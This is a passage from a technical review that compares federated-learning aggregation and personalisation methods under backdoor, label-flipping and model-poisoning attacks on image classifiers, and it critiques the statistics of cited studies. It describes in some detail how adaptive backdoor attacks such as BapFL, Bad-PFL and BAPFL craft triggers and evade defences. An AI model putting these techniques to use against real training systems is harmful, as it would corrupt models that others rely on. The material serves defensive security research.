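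FedAvg had the lowest ASR in three of the nine settings, FedNova and SCAFFOLD in two each, and FedProx and unweighted averaging in one each. In two settings, the lowest ASR was less than 0.1 points below the next lowest. If all five methods were equally vulnerable and chance decided each setting independently, some method would have the lowest ASR in at least three of nine settings about 94% of the time. FedAvg also had the lowest average ASR over the nine settings, at 78%, but the highest was only 82%.

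The largest change in ranking came on CIFAR-100. SCAFFOLD had a lower ASR than FedAvg at α = 0.125 (44% versus 50%) but a higher one at α = 0.3 (72% versus 42%). Results from only one of these α values could therefore mislead a reader about whether SCAFFOLD is more vulnerable to backdoors than FedAvg.

Differences in how well the models learned the ordinary task may explain much of this reversal. At α = 0.3, the attack cut the accuracy of the other four methods from about 29% to between 23% and 25%, but SCAFFOLD stayed at 29%. At α = 0.5, all five methods reached about 30% accuracy and ASRs of 75% to 78%. On CIFAR-100, the models that learned the ordinary task better also learned the backdoor better, and SCAFFOLD at α = 0.3 fits this pattern. Comparing methods at the same clean accuracy, the last of the four tests for accidental resistance, would show whether anything else made SCAFFOLD differ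 from the other methods.

Arazzi and colleagues report a single value for each setting, without a measure of spread, and don't mention repeating any run. Differences of a few points could therefore be noise.

### One malicious client

With one malicious client, SCAFFOLD did better. Arazzi and colleagues left CIFAR-100 out of this comparison because the backdoor was ineffective on that dataset under every method. The table again gives ASR in per cent.

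| Dataset | α | Unweighted | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | SCAFFOLD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | FedProx |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 40.6 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 34.7 | SCAFFOLD |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 32.3 | SCAFFOLD |
| FashionMNIST | 0.125 | 64.6 | 37.2 | 33.9 | 55.3 | 39.2 | FedProx |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 84.6 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.9 | SCAFFOLD |
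| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 72.4 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 70.9 | 47.7 | SCAFFOLD |

SCAFFOLD had the lowest ASR in four of the six settings and FedProx in the other two. This is weak evidence in SCAFFOLD's favour, because some method would lead in at least four of six settings about 8% of the time by chance. SCAFFOLD's only large lead was 10 points over FedAvg on FashionMNIST at α = 0.5, and its two leads on CIFAR-10 were under one point.

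SCAFFOLD had a lower ASR than FedAvg in eight of the 15 backdoor settings, FedNova did in six, and FedProx did in five. The number of malicious clients affected ASR far more than the method did. On CIFAR-10, average ASR across the five methods rose from 36% with one malicious client to 84% with three.

#### Whose data the attacker has

Unweighted averaging had the highest ASR in five of the six settings with one malicious client, probably because that client had less than a tenth of the data. If it had 5%, FedAvg would give it 5% of the weight and unweighted averaging would give it 10%. An attacker with 20% of the data would have more weight under FedAvg. The result probably depends on which client was malicious, so it doesn't show that weighting by sample count protects a model.

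The same effect may explain FedNova's results on FashionMNIST, which are closer to those of unweighted averaging than to those of FedAvg at every α. When all clients make the same number of passes over their data, FedNova gives their updates almost equal weight, however large or small their datasets are.

Arazzi and colleagues print a different formula for FedNova, which multiplies each client's sample count by its step count instead of dividing by it. If every client made the same number of passes over its data, that formula would weight clients by the square of their sample counts. An attacker with 5% of the data would then have a weight of only 2.4% if the other nine clients shared the rest equally. FedNova should therefore have had a lower ASR than FedAvg on FashionMNIST, but its ASR was 7 to 18 points higher. The experiments probably used the correct rule, provided that the same client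 was malicious in each run.

### How the class-masking rule works

Arazzi and colleagues designed their masking rule mainly for non-IID data. They say that it is "not explicitly designed as a defense mechanism", although they also list resistance to attacks among its benefits. The rule exploits the fact that clients with skewed data become good at different classes. In each round, the server does the following:

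1. It tests every client's model on its own labelled validation data and finds the class on which that model is most accurate.
2. It computes how sensitive the model's loss on that class is to each parameter (the gradient).
3. It gives the half of the parameters with the largest gradients a mask value of 1, and the other half 0.5.
4. It blends this mask with the client's previous one, giving the old mask 40% of the weight.
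5. It multiplies each client's parameters by the client's mask and averages the results.

The new global model is

$$w_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,(M_i\odot w^i_{t+1})}{\sum_i\omega_i}$$

where $w^i_{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model, $M_i$ is its mask, ⊙ multiplies the two parameter by parameter, and $\omega_i$ is the sum of the mask's values.

The weights $\omega_i$, which are meant to give relevant clients more influence, are all equal as described. Every mask assigns 1 to half the parameters and 0.5 to the other half, so its average is always 0.75. The weights would differ only if the server used one fixed gradient threshold for all clients, as a line in the algorithm suggests, instead of the separate thresholds described in the text.

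The server also applies the mask to the models themselves, not to their updates. Suppose all ten clients return a value of 0.8 for some parameter, and three masks keep it while seven halve it. Leaving aside the blending with earlier masks, the global value becomes (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 instead of 0.8. The rule shrinks parameters in every round, and clients have to relearn some of what the server removed. This may be one reason training was slower than under FedAvg.

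The rule nevertheless improved accuracy in eight of the nine settings when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.125, for example, it reached 60.2%, compared with 52.4% for FedAvg. The published results don't include a control that keeps a random half of each client's parameters, which would show how much of this gain, and of any resistance to attacks, comes from selecting parameters by class.

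The masking rule also uses labelled examples of every class, which the other methods in the comparison don't have. The server may not have such examples when the clients' data are private, and a server that has them could also run a defence such as FLTrust. Testing every model makes aggregation slower, at 6.45 seconds per round compared with 0.15 seconds for FedAvg.

The formula does not protect against arbitrary updates. A mask can at most halve a parameter, so a single model-poisoning client can still move the global model anywhere by sending values up to twice as large as it would need under unweighted averaging.

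### The masking rule under backdoor attacks

All figures in this table are percentages.

| Dataset | α | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one attacker | ASR, one attacker | Accuracy, three attackers | ASR, three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 60.2 | 35.2 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 66.4 | 53.5 | 7.8 | 17.0 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 11.3 | 32.3 | 89.8 |
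| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.0 | not reported | not reported | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 35.5 | not reported | not reported | 1.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 36.5 | not reported | not reported | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.125 | 78.2 | 44.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 10.5 | 20.7 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 11.7 | 44.8 | 99.9 |

#### One attacker

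With one malicious client, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 5% and 13%. A model without a backdoor would score about 10% if the measurement included target-class images, so the attack may have had almost no effect on triggered inputs.

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, the masking rule was more accurate under attack than any averaging method and had about a third of their ASR. At α = 0.3, its accuracy was about the same as theirs. It did worst at α = 0.125, the most skewed data, which it was meant to handle. There the attack lowered its accuracy by 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on FashionMNIST, compared with 5 and 3 under FedAvg.

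#### Three attackers

With three malicious clients, the attack success rate was between 90% and 100%, but accuracy collapsed. Arazzi and colleagues count this as a failed attack, because a backdoor is useful only if the model works well enough for somebody to deploy it. The server already holds validation data, which would reveal an accuracy of 12%.

This interpretation is reasonable for an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the models were no more accurate than random guessing among 100 classes, and they gave the target label to almost every triggered image. They probably gave that label to nearly every image, with or without a trigger, in which case the high ASR would not be evidence of a backdoor.

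Some of the other models did contain a real backdoor. On FashionMNIST at α = 0.5, the model still classified 44.8% of ordinary images correctly. Even if it got every target-class image right, it must have classified at least about 39% of images from the other classes correctly. With the trigger added, it assigned virtually all images from those classes to the target class. An operator would still notice that accuracy had halved.

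The same result is a success for a saboteur. Under the class-masking rule, three clients with triggers in a fifth of their images reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy at α = 0.3 from 66.4% to 17.0%. The same attack lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points under FedAvg. The saboteurs didn't need to magnify their updates or know anything about the masks. An operator who notices the damage still can't tell from it which clients are responsible, and so may be unable to finish training.

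On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, ASR stayed low while the model was learning, then rose as accuracy fell. Arazzi and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradients shrink once learning levels off, so gradients related to the backdoor pass the threshold and enter the masks. But the server computes those gradients on its own validation images, which presumably carry no triggers, so it's unclear why parameters that matter to the backdoor would stand out.

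They also suggest stopping early, watching for a drop in accuracy, and filtering out clients whose updates cause it. Since the server has validation data, it could keep the most accurate model from before the collapse. This might turn the rule into a practical defence, but they don't test it.

### Flipped labels

The third experiment tested untargeted sabotage directly. A nominal 49% of clients were malicious, which can mean at most four of ten. They randomly changed the labels of 40% of their data. If clients had equal amounts of data, about 16% of all labels would be wrong. The table shows how much each method's final accuracy under attack differed from FedAvg's.

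| Dataset | α | Unweighted | FedProx | FedNova | SCAFFOLD | Masking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −6.1 | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | +5.0 | +7.3 | +2.7 | +4.3 | +15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | +6.1 |
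| FashionMNIST | 0.125 | −8.0 | −12.2 | −1.1 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +4.0 |

Again, no averaging method was consistently best. SCAFFOLD was 6.1 below FedAvg on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.125 and 6.1 above it at α = 0.3. FedProx ranged from 12.2 below FedAvg to 7.3 above it. FedNova stayed closest to FedAvg, slightly ahead in five settings and slightly behind in four.

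Under attack, the masking rule was more accurate than FedAvg in eight of the nine settings, but it was also more accurate in those eight without an attack. It is unclear how often the rule lost less accuracy to the attack than FedAvg did, because the unit of the reported figures is ambiguous. Arazzi and colleagues refer to percentage points in the text but use the same notation elsewhere for relative percentages. The rule's advantage over FedAvg was greater under attack in six of the nine settings if the figures are percentage points, but in only three if they are relative percentages.

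Arazzi and colleagues conclude that FedNova and SCAFFOLD struggle more because they depend on step counts and correction terms, which clients can manipulate. The concern is justified, but this experiment doesn't support their conclusion, because none of the attackers manipulated these values and FedNova did at least as well as FedAvg on average.

### What other comparisons found

Few other studies appear to test three or more of these methods under the same attack. These studies agree that FedProx offers no reliable advantage over FedAvg, but the evidence on FedNova and SCAFFOLD is mixed.

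#### FedNova

Pacioni and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedProx and FedNova, repeating every configuration ten times with a new division of the data each time. FedNova did somewhat better than the other two. Random noise reduced FedAvg and FedProx almost to guessing, and FedNova was only marginally more accurate than they were. FedNova partly resisted one label flipper among ten clients but became much less stable with three. It also stopped converging as more clients reversed the sign of their updates.

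This is better evidence than a single run, but it doesn't establish how large FedNova's advantage is. The significance tests compare each method with FedGP, the study's own aggregation rule, so they don't test FedNova against FedAvg. Without an attack, FedNova's results on the tissue images also varied widely between runs.

Soubih and colleagues also found that FedNova resisted flipped labels better than FedAvg, although they may not have tested the correct FedNova rule. In Arazzi and colleagues' label-flipping test, FedNova's average lead over FedAvg was only about 0.5. The three studies suggest that FedNova helps slightly at best against label flipping and does not protect against arbitrary updates.

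#### SCAFFOLD

Lyu and colleagues also ran their six backdoor attacks against SCAFFOLD. The table shows the average ASR, in per cent, on clients' personalised models for SCAFFOLD, FedAvg and FedProx.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 54.0 |
| N-BaIoT (network traffic) | 0.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 79.6 |

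The 22-point gap on CIFAR-100 is the strongest sign that SCAFFOLD might have some accidental resistance. Without an attack, accuracy was almost the same, at 77.1% for SCAFFOLD and 77.7% for FedAvg, so poor learning doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which Lyu and colleagues put at 0.6% to 5%. But Arazzi and colleagues found no such gap on the same dataset at the same α. With three malicious clients among ten, the ASR was 76% under SCAFFOLD and 75% under FedAvg.

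The two studies differ in their attacks, the share of malicious clients and the way they measure the result. To personalise the models, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned FedAvg and FedProx for a fixed number of passes over each client's data, but used other settings for SCAFFOLD. Some of the gap could come from this personalisation step.

SCAFFOLD's advantage disappeared under PFedBA, a stronger attack designed by Lyu and colleagues. PFedBA chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in nearly the same way as learning the ordinary task. Honest training then tends to reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time under all three methods on all four datasets, even though the attackers didn't know which method the server used.

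SCAFFOLD can also weaken a defence at the server. The next table shows the ASR of a basic backdoor attack, in per cent. The FLAME defence removes models unlike the majority, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

| Dataset and defence | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, none | 49.6 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| FashionMNIST, Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 10.6 | 29.5 |
| FashionMNIST, FLAME | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
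| N-BaIoT, none | 92.7 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| N-BaIoT, Multi-Krum | 10.4 | 14.8 | 67.7 |
| N-BaIoT, FLAME | 4.9 | 4.7 | 59.9 |

On N-BaIoT, both defences nearly stopped the attack under FedAvg but not under SCAFFOLD. This may be because the server filtered out the malicious models but still added their correction terms to the shared correction, which would push honest clients towards the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the pattern doesn't hold for every attack. When the server used a trimmed mean on N-BaIoT, Neurotoxin succeeded 44% of the time under FedAvg and 17% under SCAFFOLD.

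#### The choice of attack

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of averaging method. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests of FedAvg, a distributed attack like the one Arazzi and colleagues used succeeded 38% of the time, while two attacks that optimise their triggers succeeded 97% and 100% of the time. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, the distributed attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time, while the other two succeeded 60% and 98% of the time.

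The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared FedSGD, in which clients send a single gradient, with FedOpt, which adds an optimiser at the server, and averaged the results over a range of defences. On non-IID MNIST, a backdoor that uses rare inputs succeeded 32% of the time under FedSGD and 79% under FedOpt. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with success rates of 48% under FedSGD and 35% under FedOpt.

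*ATR-Bench* compares FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD only without attackers. All its attack tests use FedProx for local training and vary the defence at the server, so they can't show whether FedProx itself helps resist poisoning.

Comparing the methods' accuracy losses under attack would need care because their accuracy can differ widely even without an attack. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, FedNova reached only 27.9% without an attack, compared with 68.9% for FedAvg, so it had far less accuracy to lose.

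## Methods that keep layers local or share class averages

FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD train one model for all clients. Two other approaches to non-IID data share less. In personalised federated learning, each client ends up with its own model, and some versions keep part of that model private. In prototype-based learning, clients exchange only an average feature vector for each class. Neither approach is meant to stop attackers, but existing backdoors seldom worked well against them. However, attacks designed for these methods succeeded at least 59% of the time in their main tests.

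### What clients share

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains most of the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers (features). The final layers, or classifier head, turn those features into a score for each class. The extractor includes batch normalisation layers, which rescale its features.

| Method | What a client sends | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FedRep, FedPer | Its feature extractor | Its classifier head |
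| FedBN | All layers except batch normalisation | Its batch normalisation layers |
| FedProto (prototype-based) | The average feature vector of each class in its data | Its whole model |
| Ditto | A full copy of the global model, trained on its data | A second, personal model |

In the standard forms of these methods, the server averages whatever it receives, so arbitrary updates remain dangerous. Under FedRep, for example, one client can fill the shared extractor with noise, leaving the honest clients' private heads with useless features. Researchers found resistance only to backdoors.

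### Why a backdoor may not carry over

A backdoor works only if the extractor turns the trigger into a feature and the head connects that feature to the attacker's target class. FedRep shares the extractor but keeps the head local.

Suppose the target class is "horse", and a picture of a dog scores 4 for dog and 1 for horse. The attacker trains its extractor so that the trigger sets an otherwise unused feature to 1, and gives this feature a weight of 6 towards horse in its own classification head. With the trigger, the horse score rises to 1 + 6 = 7, above the 4 for dog, so the attacker's model classifies the picture as a horse.

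An honest client receives this extractor but trains its own head. Each weight in the head changes in proportion to the value of its feature. This feature is always 0 on clean images, so its weight stays near its random starting value, say 0.1. The horse class then scores 1.1, and the honest client's model still predicts "dog".

FedBN hinders the attacker less directly, by having each client keep its own batch normalisation layers. These layers standardise a feature, multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. If the attacker's layer has a scale of 2 and a shift of −1, it turns a standardised trigger signal of 1.5 into 2. An honest client's layer with a scale of 0.5 and the same shift turns it into −0.25, which most image networks then set to zero. The signal disappears only if the clients' layers differ enough, which depends on how much their data differ.

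### The 2023 study of personalised methods

In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran 600 experiments in what they describe as the first study of backdoors in personalised federated learning. They tested six personalised methods against four data-poisoning attacks, whose triggers were unusual images, a small pixel pattern, a faint cartoon overlay and a wave pattern. For CIFAR-10, they split the data among 100 clients at α = 0.5, and the server selected ten clients in each of 1,000 rounds. One malicious client took part in every tenth round.

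The overlay was the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, it succeeded 97.5% of the time under FedAvg and 95.6% under Ditto. FedRep kept its success rate below 20% and those of the other attacks below 10%. FedBN kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% on the same network.

Methods that share the whole model did not help against poisoning. One of them, pFedMe, seemed to resist it when clients made three passes over their data per round, but attack success rose by 15% when they made six.

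Further tests support the explanation above. Under FedRep, triggered images formed their own cluster in the shared feature space, so the extractor had learned the trigger and the private heads stopped the attack. FedBN gave no protection on ResNet-18 when the data were IID. Keeping only the learned scales and shifts private worked better than FedBN, but keeping only the running averages private let attack success reach 90%.

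Qin and colleagues used the finding to design a defence, Simple-Tuning, in which each client resets its head after training and retrains it on its own data. On FedAvg models, this cut the overlay's success rate from 97.5% to 47.2% on ResNet-18 and from 76.7% to 13.8% on a smaller network. Retraining the head without resetting it had no effect. The dog example suggests why. Under FedAvg, the honest client receives the weight of 6, and clean images never activate the feature, so training on them doesn't change the weight.

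The study did not cover attackers who control their own training. Its conclusion leaves open whether someone could design a stronger attack that gets past FedRep.

### BapFL

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents such an attack on methods with private heads and tests it on FedPer. The attacker trains its head only on clean data, so that the head resembles those of honest clients. It then freezes the head and trains the extractor until triggered images produce the ordinary features of the target class. In the example, the trigger now produces the features of a real horse, which honest heads already respond to. During this step, the attacker also adds random noise to its head so that the attack works on a range of heads.

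On MNIST, ordinary data poisoning succeeded 14% of the time, the best older attack 37% and BapFL 94%. On CIFAR-10, BapFL succeeded 59% of the time, about 36 points more than the best older attack. Freezing the head without adding noise was enough to reach 78% on MNIST and 49% on CIFAR-10.

The set-up favoured the attackers, because two of the five clients in every attack round were malicious. But a single malicious client per round still achieved a success rate of 90% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum reduced BapFL's success rate on MNIST to 9%, but it rose back to 71% when Ye and colleagues limited how far the poisoned extractor could move from a clean one.

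### Bad-PFL

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, first tested which layers stop older backdoors from working. They took attacked FedBN and FedRep models, froze the shared layers and retrained only the private ones for 15 steps on clean and triggered images. Attack success rose to between 96% and 99%, whereas the same retraining on models without a backdoor left it at about 10%. The shared layers therefore already contained the backdoor, but the private layers had not responded to it.

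Bad-PFL changes the trigger, using a small neural network to generate a faint pattern for each image that contains features of the target class, as the global model recognises them. A second pattern suppresses the features of the image's true class. Each pattern changes a pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Honest clients' models learn to link the target class's features to that class from the clients' own images, so training on clean data doesn't erase the link.

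The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, with ten malicious clients among 100.

| Method | Six older attacks | Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64–97% | 99.9% |
| Ditto | 69–79% | 94.1% |
| FedBN | 28–59% | 82.2% |
| FedRep | 13–28% | 98.0% |

FedRep resisted the older attacks best, but Bad-PFL was more successful against it than against FedBN. Fan and colleagues suggest that clients sharing an extractor have more features in common for the trigger to exploit. Robust aggregation gave FedRep little protection, as Bad-PFL still succeeded 96% of the time under Multi-Krum and 77% under the median.

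It is unclear how much of this success comes from poisoning. Small, carefully computed changes to an image can fool even classifiers trained without any attack, and Bad-PFL computes its trigger from the global model. Fan and colleagues don't report how often their triggers work on models trained without malicious clients. If that rate were high, changing what clients share or how the server aggregates it would not stop the attack.

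In the same paper's tests with FedRep on CIFAR-10, however, BapFL succeeded only 18% to 25% of the time against three defences, including Simple-Tuning, while Bad-PFL succeeded 89% to 92% of the time. Lyu and colleagues report that their PFedBA attack also works against ten personalised methods, including FedBN, FedRep and Ditto.

### Conflicting results for FedBN

FedBN's resistance to poisoning depends heavily on the experiment. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded less than 20% of the time when one malicious client took part in every tenth round. Ye and colleagues called FedBN's protection "negligible" when two of the five clients in every attack round were malicious.

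The number of attackers cannot be the whole explanation. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set-up as Fan and colleagues, with ten malicious clients among 100, α = 0.5 and the same size of network. Yet a classic pixel-pattern trigger succeeded 95% of the time under FedBN, compared with the 28% to 59% that Fan and colleagues measured for older attacks. Details such as the trigger and the share of poisoned images probably matter too. The paper's own attack, which alters an image's overall brightness component instead of a small patch, succeeded 97% of the time, but that two-point lead is smaller than the reported standard deviations.

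### Ditto depends on the server's model

Ditto keeps no layers private. Each client helps to train a global model and also trains a personal one, with a penalty on the squared distance between them. Suppose a client's own loss for one parameter $v$ is ½$v^2$, the global model's value is $w$ and the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(v-w)^2$. The personal model then settles at

$$v=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,w$$

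At λ = 0.1, this is one eleventh of $w$, so if a model poisoner moves $w$ to 1,100, the personal model $v$ moves to 100. Plain averaging puts no limit on $w$, and therefore none on $v$. An aggregation rule that kept $w$ near the honest average would protect both models.

Experiments show the same dependence for backdoors. Under Neurotoxin, Fan and colleagues measured 95% attack success on Ditto's global model and 69% on the personal models. Removing the penalty cut the personal models' rate to 10% but also stopped them from learning from other clients. When Qin and colleagues reduced the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.01, attack success fell only slightly and training became much slower.

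### Sharing class averages

In FedProto, client $c$ computes a prototype $P_c^{(k)}$ for each class $k$, which is the average feature vector of its images in that class. The server combines them into a global prototype:

$$\bar P^{(k)}=\sum_c\frac{n_c^{(k)}}{\sum_j n_j^{(k)}}\,P_c^{(k)}$$

where $n_c^{(k)}$ is the number of images of class $k$ that client $c$ has. Each client then trains its own model with a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the global prototype of its class.

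Clients share no layers, so a backdoor in the attacker's network cannot spread directly to other clients' networks. False prototypes can shift the features that honest clients' extractors produce, but each honest client trains its own head on clean data.

In *BAPFL*, Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe prototype-based learning as "inherently resistant to existing backdoor attacks". On MNIST, a standard backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time under ordinary federated learning, but only about 10% to 20% of the time with prototypes. Part of the difference came from the data split, which left some clients with no images of the target class, so their models never learned to predict it. When Zeng and colleagues gave every client such images, the attack succeeded more often.

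They then designed BAPFL, an attack on prototypes that is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' BapFL despite the name. It has two parts:

- Malicious clients send prototypes that push each class's global prototype away from the features of triggered images. Honest clients follow the global prototype, so their models become less likely to recognise a triggered image's true class.
- The attacker optimises a separate trigger for each target class, so that triggered images land near that class's global prototype. This lets it choose a class that a given honest client has in its data. The attack assumes that the attacker may know which classes those are.

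The table shows attack success on honest clients' models, averaged over ten runs with 20 clients. The older attacks are model replacement and a distributed backdoor.

| Dataset | Older attacks, 10% malicious | BAPFL, 10% malicious | Older attacks, 40% malicious | BAPFL, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13–39% | 87% | 51–56% | 91% |
| FEMNIST | 12–14% | 87% | 29–42% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10–11% | 77% | 14% | 82% |

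"Inherently resistant" fits the CIFAR-10 results but is too strong for MNIST, where the older attacks succeeded about half the time with 40% malicious clients. *FedPD* (Tan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a defence against backdoor attacks on prototypes, but BAPFL still succeeded against it 65% to 79% of the time on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, adding false prototypes to the distributed backdoor raised its success from 10% to 46%, and also optimising the triggers raised it to 77%. Zeng and colleagues did not test optimised triggers without false prototypes. As with Bad-PFL, some of the success may come from triggers that would also fool unpoisoned models.

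Because the server weights prototypes by declared image counts, a misreporter can also gain influence by inflating its counts, as under FedAvg.

### What the obstacle still blocks

Private heads remain a real obstacle to data poisoners who use an ordinary trigger and train normally. On MNIST, such attackers reached only a 14% success rate under FedPer, even with two malicious clients among five in every attack round. The obstacle is greater when data are more skewed, because honest clients' heads then differ more. On CIFAR-10, BapFL's success rate fell from 68% at α = 3 to 18% at α = 0.1, where the data are more skewed.

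Keeping more layers private also gives some protection. Ye and colleagues found that sharing six of a network's eleven layers instead of seven cut the older attacks' success by more than 40% and lowered accuracy by about 1%. BapFL still succeeded 59% of the time with six shared layers, and sharing too few layers made the models much less accurate.

The protection can vary from run to run, even against an ordinary backdoor. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* tested FedRep with one malicious client and three honest ones. Over five runs, attack success on the honest clients averaged 63%, compared with 95% under FedAvg. But the attack almost completely succeeded in some runs and almost completely failed in others, and only Krum kept the success rate reliably low.

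BapFL, Bad-PFL and BAPFL are adaptive attacks, as is BadSFL, which targets SCAFFOLD. None of the studies of FedBN, FedRep or FedProto described here proves a limit on what an attacker who knows the method can achieve.

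## Rules built to handle non-IID data and attackers together

FedRep and FedProto stop some backdoors, although they were not designed to. A designed defence comes with a theorem that bounds how many attackers the server can tolerate and how much error remains. Such theorems exist for non-IID data, but the error bound grows as honest clients' data diverge, and a model with a small error on honest data can still contain a backdoor.

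### What a robust rule promises

Suppose $n$ clients send vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and up to $f$ of them are Byzantine, a share δ = $f/n$. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule $F$ robust with coefficient κ if

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients, where $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. The expression after κ is the group's variance, the mean squared distance of its updates from their own average. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. Whatever the attackers send, the result then stays within √κ times the honest clients' typical distance from their average.

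Plain averaging does not meet the definition for any finite κ. If nine honest clients send 0 and an attacker sends 10, the honest variance is 0, so a robust rule must return exactly 0, but the average is 1. FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD fail the definition for the same reason.

### An honest client can look like an attacker

As with flipped labels, the server can't distinguish an honest client with rare data from an attacker, and this sets a lower limit on κ. Suppose ten clients, at most two of them Byzantine, each send one number, and the server receives eight 0s and two 1s.

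- If the clients that sent 1 are attackers, the honest clients agree completely, and a robust rule must return 0.
- If they are honest clients with rare data, and two attackers are among those that sent 0, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25. The server has received the same ten numbers, so the rule again returns 0 and is off by 0.25.

In the second case, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance among honest clients is 0.1875, so κ must be at least 1/3. The same argument shows that no rule can have a κ below $f/(n-2f)$. If the rare clients had sent 10 instead of 1, the error would have been 2.5. Non-IID data weaken every robust rule because the guarantee is a multiple of the spread among honest clients.

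Some rules fail on non-IID data even without attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on MNIST with 20 honest clients and some classes much rarer than others. They also designed a "mimic" attack, in which all attackers copy one honest client and so give its data too much influence. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original. In the mimic test, five of the 25 clients were attackers. The table shows percentage accuracy on non-IID data.

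| Rule | No attackers, some classes rare | Mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

On IID data, every rule kept at least 90% accuracy under the mimic attack.

### The error floor

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that this ambiguity limits any training method. They assume that a share δ of clients is Byzantine and that each honest client's loss has a curvature between μ > 0 and 1. They also assume that, wherever the model is, honest clients' gradients have a mean squared distance of at most ζ² from their average, $\nabla f$. For any method, some set of losses meets these conditions and leaves the final model with

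$$\mathbb E\|\nabla f\|^2\ \ge\ \text{order of }\delta\zeta^2$$

The loss then stays above its minimum by at least the order of δζ²/μ, no matter how many rounds of training are run. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this lower bound, and doubling the distances between honest gradients quadruples it.

The earlier floor for flipped labels was of order δ²ξ², where ξ is the largest distance for any honest client rather than the average. If a share δ of honest clients lies at distance $d$ from the rest, ζ² is about δ$d^2$ and the two expressions agree.

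The floor disappears if all honest gradients are zero at the same model, which can happen when a network is large enough to fit every client's data. The proof for this case requires the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their average to be at most $B^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, with $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With $c=1$ and 10% attackers ($\delta=0.1$), $B^2$ must be below 0.17, so an honest gradient would typically differ from the average by less than 41% of the average's length. This is a strict condition for clients that hold different classes.

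### Fewer than half can be too many

A fixed limit ζ² doesn't hold even for simple linear regression, where the distance between two clients' gradients can grow without bound as the model moves away from the optimum. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac1{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i-\nabla L_H\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

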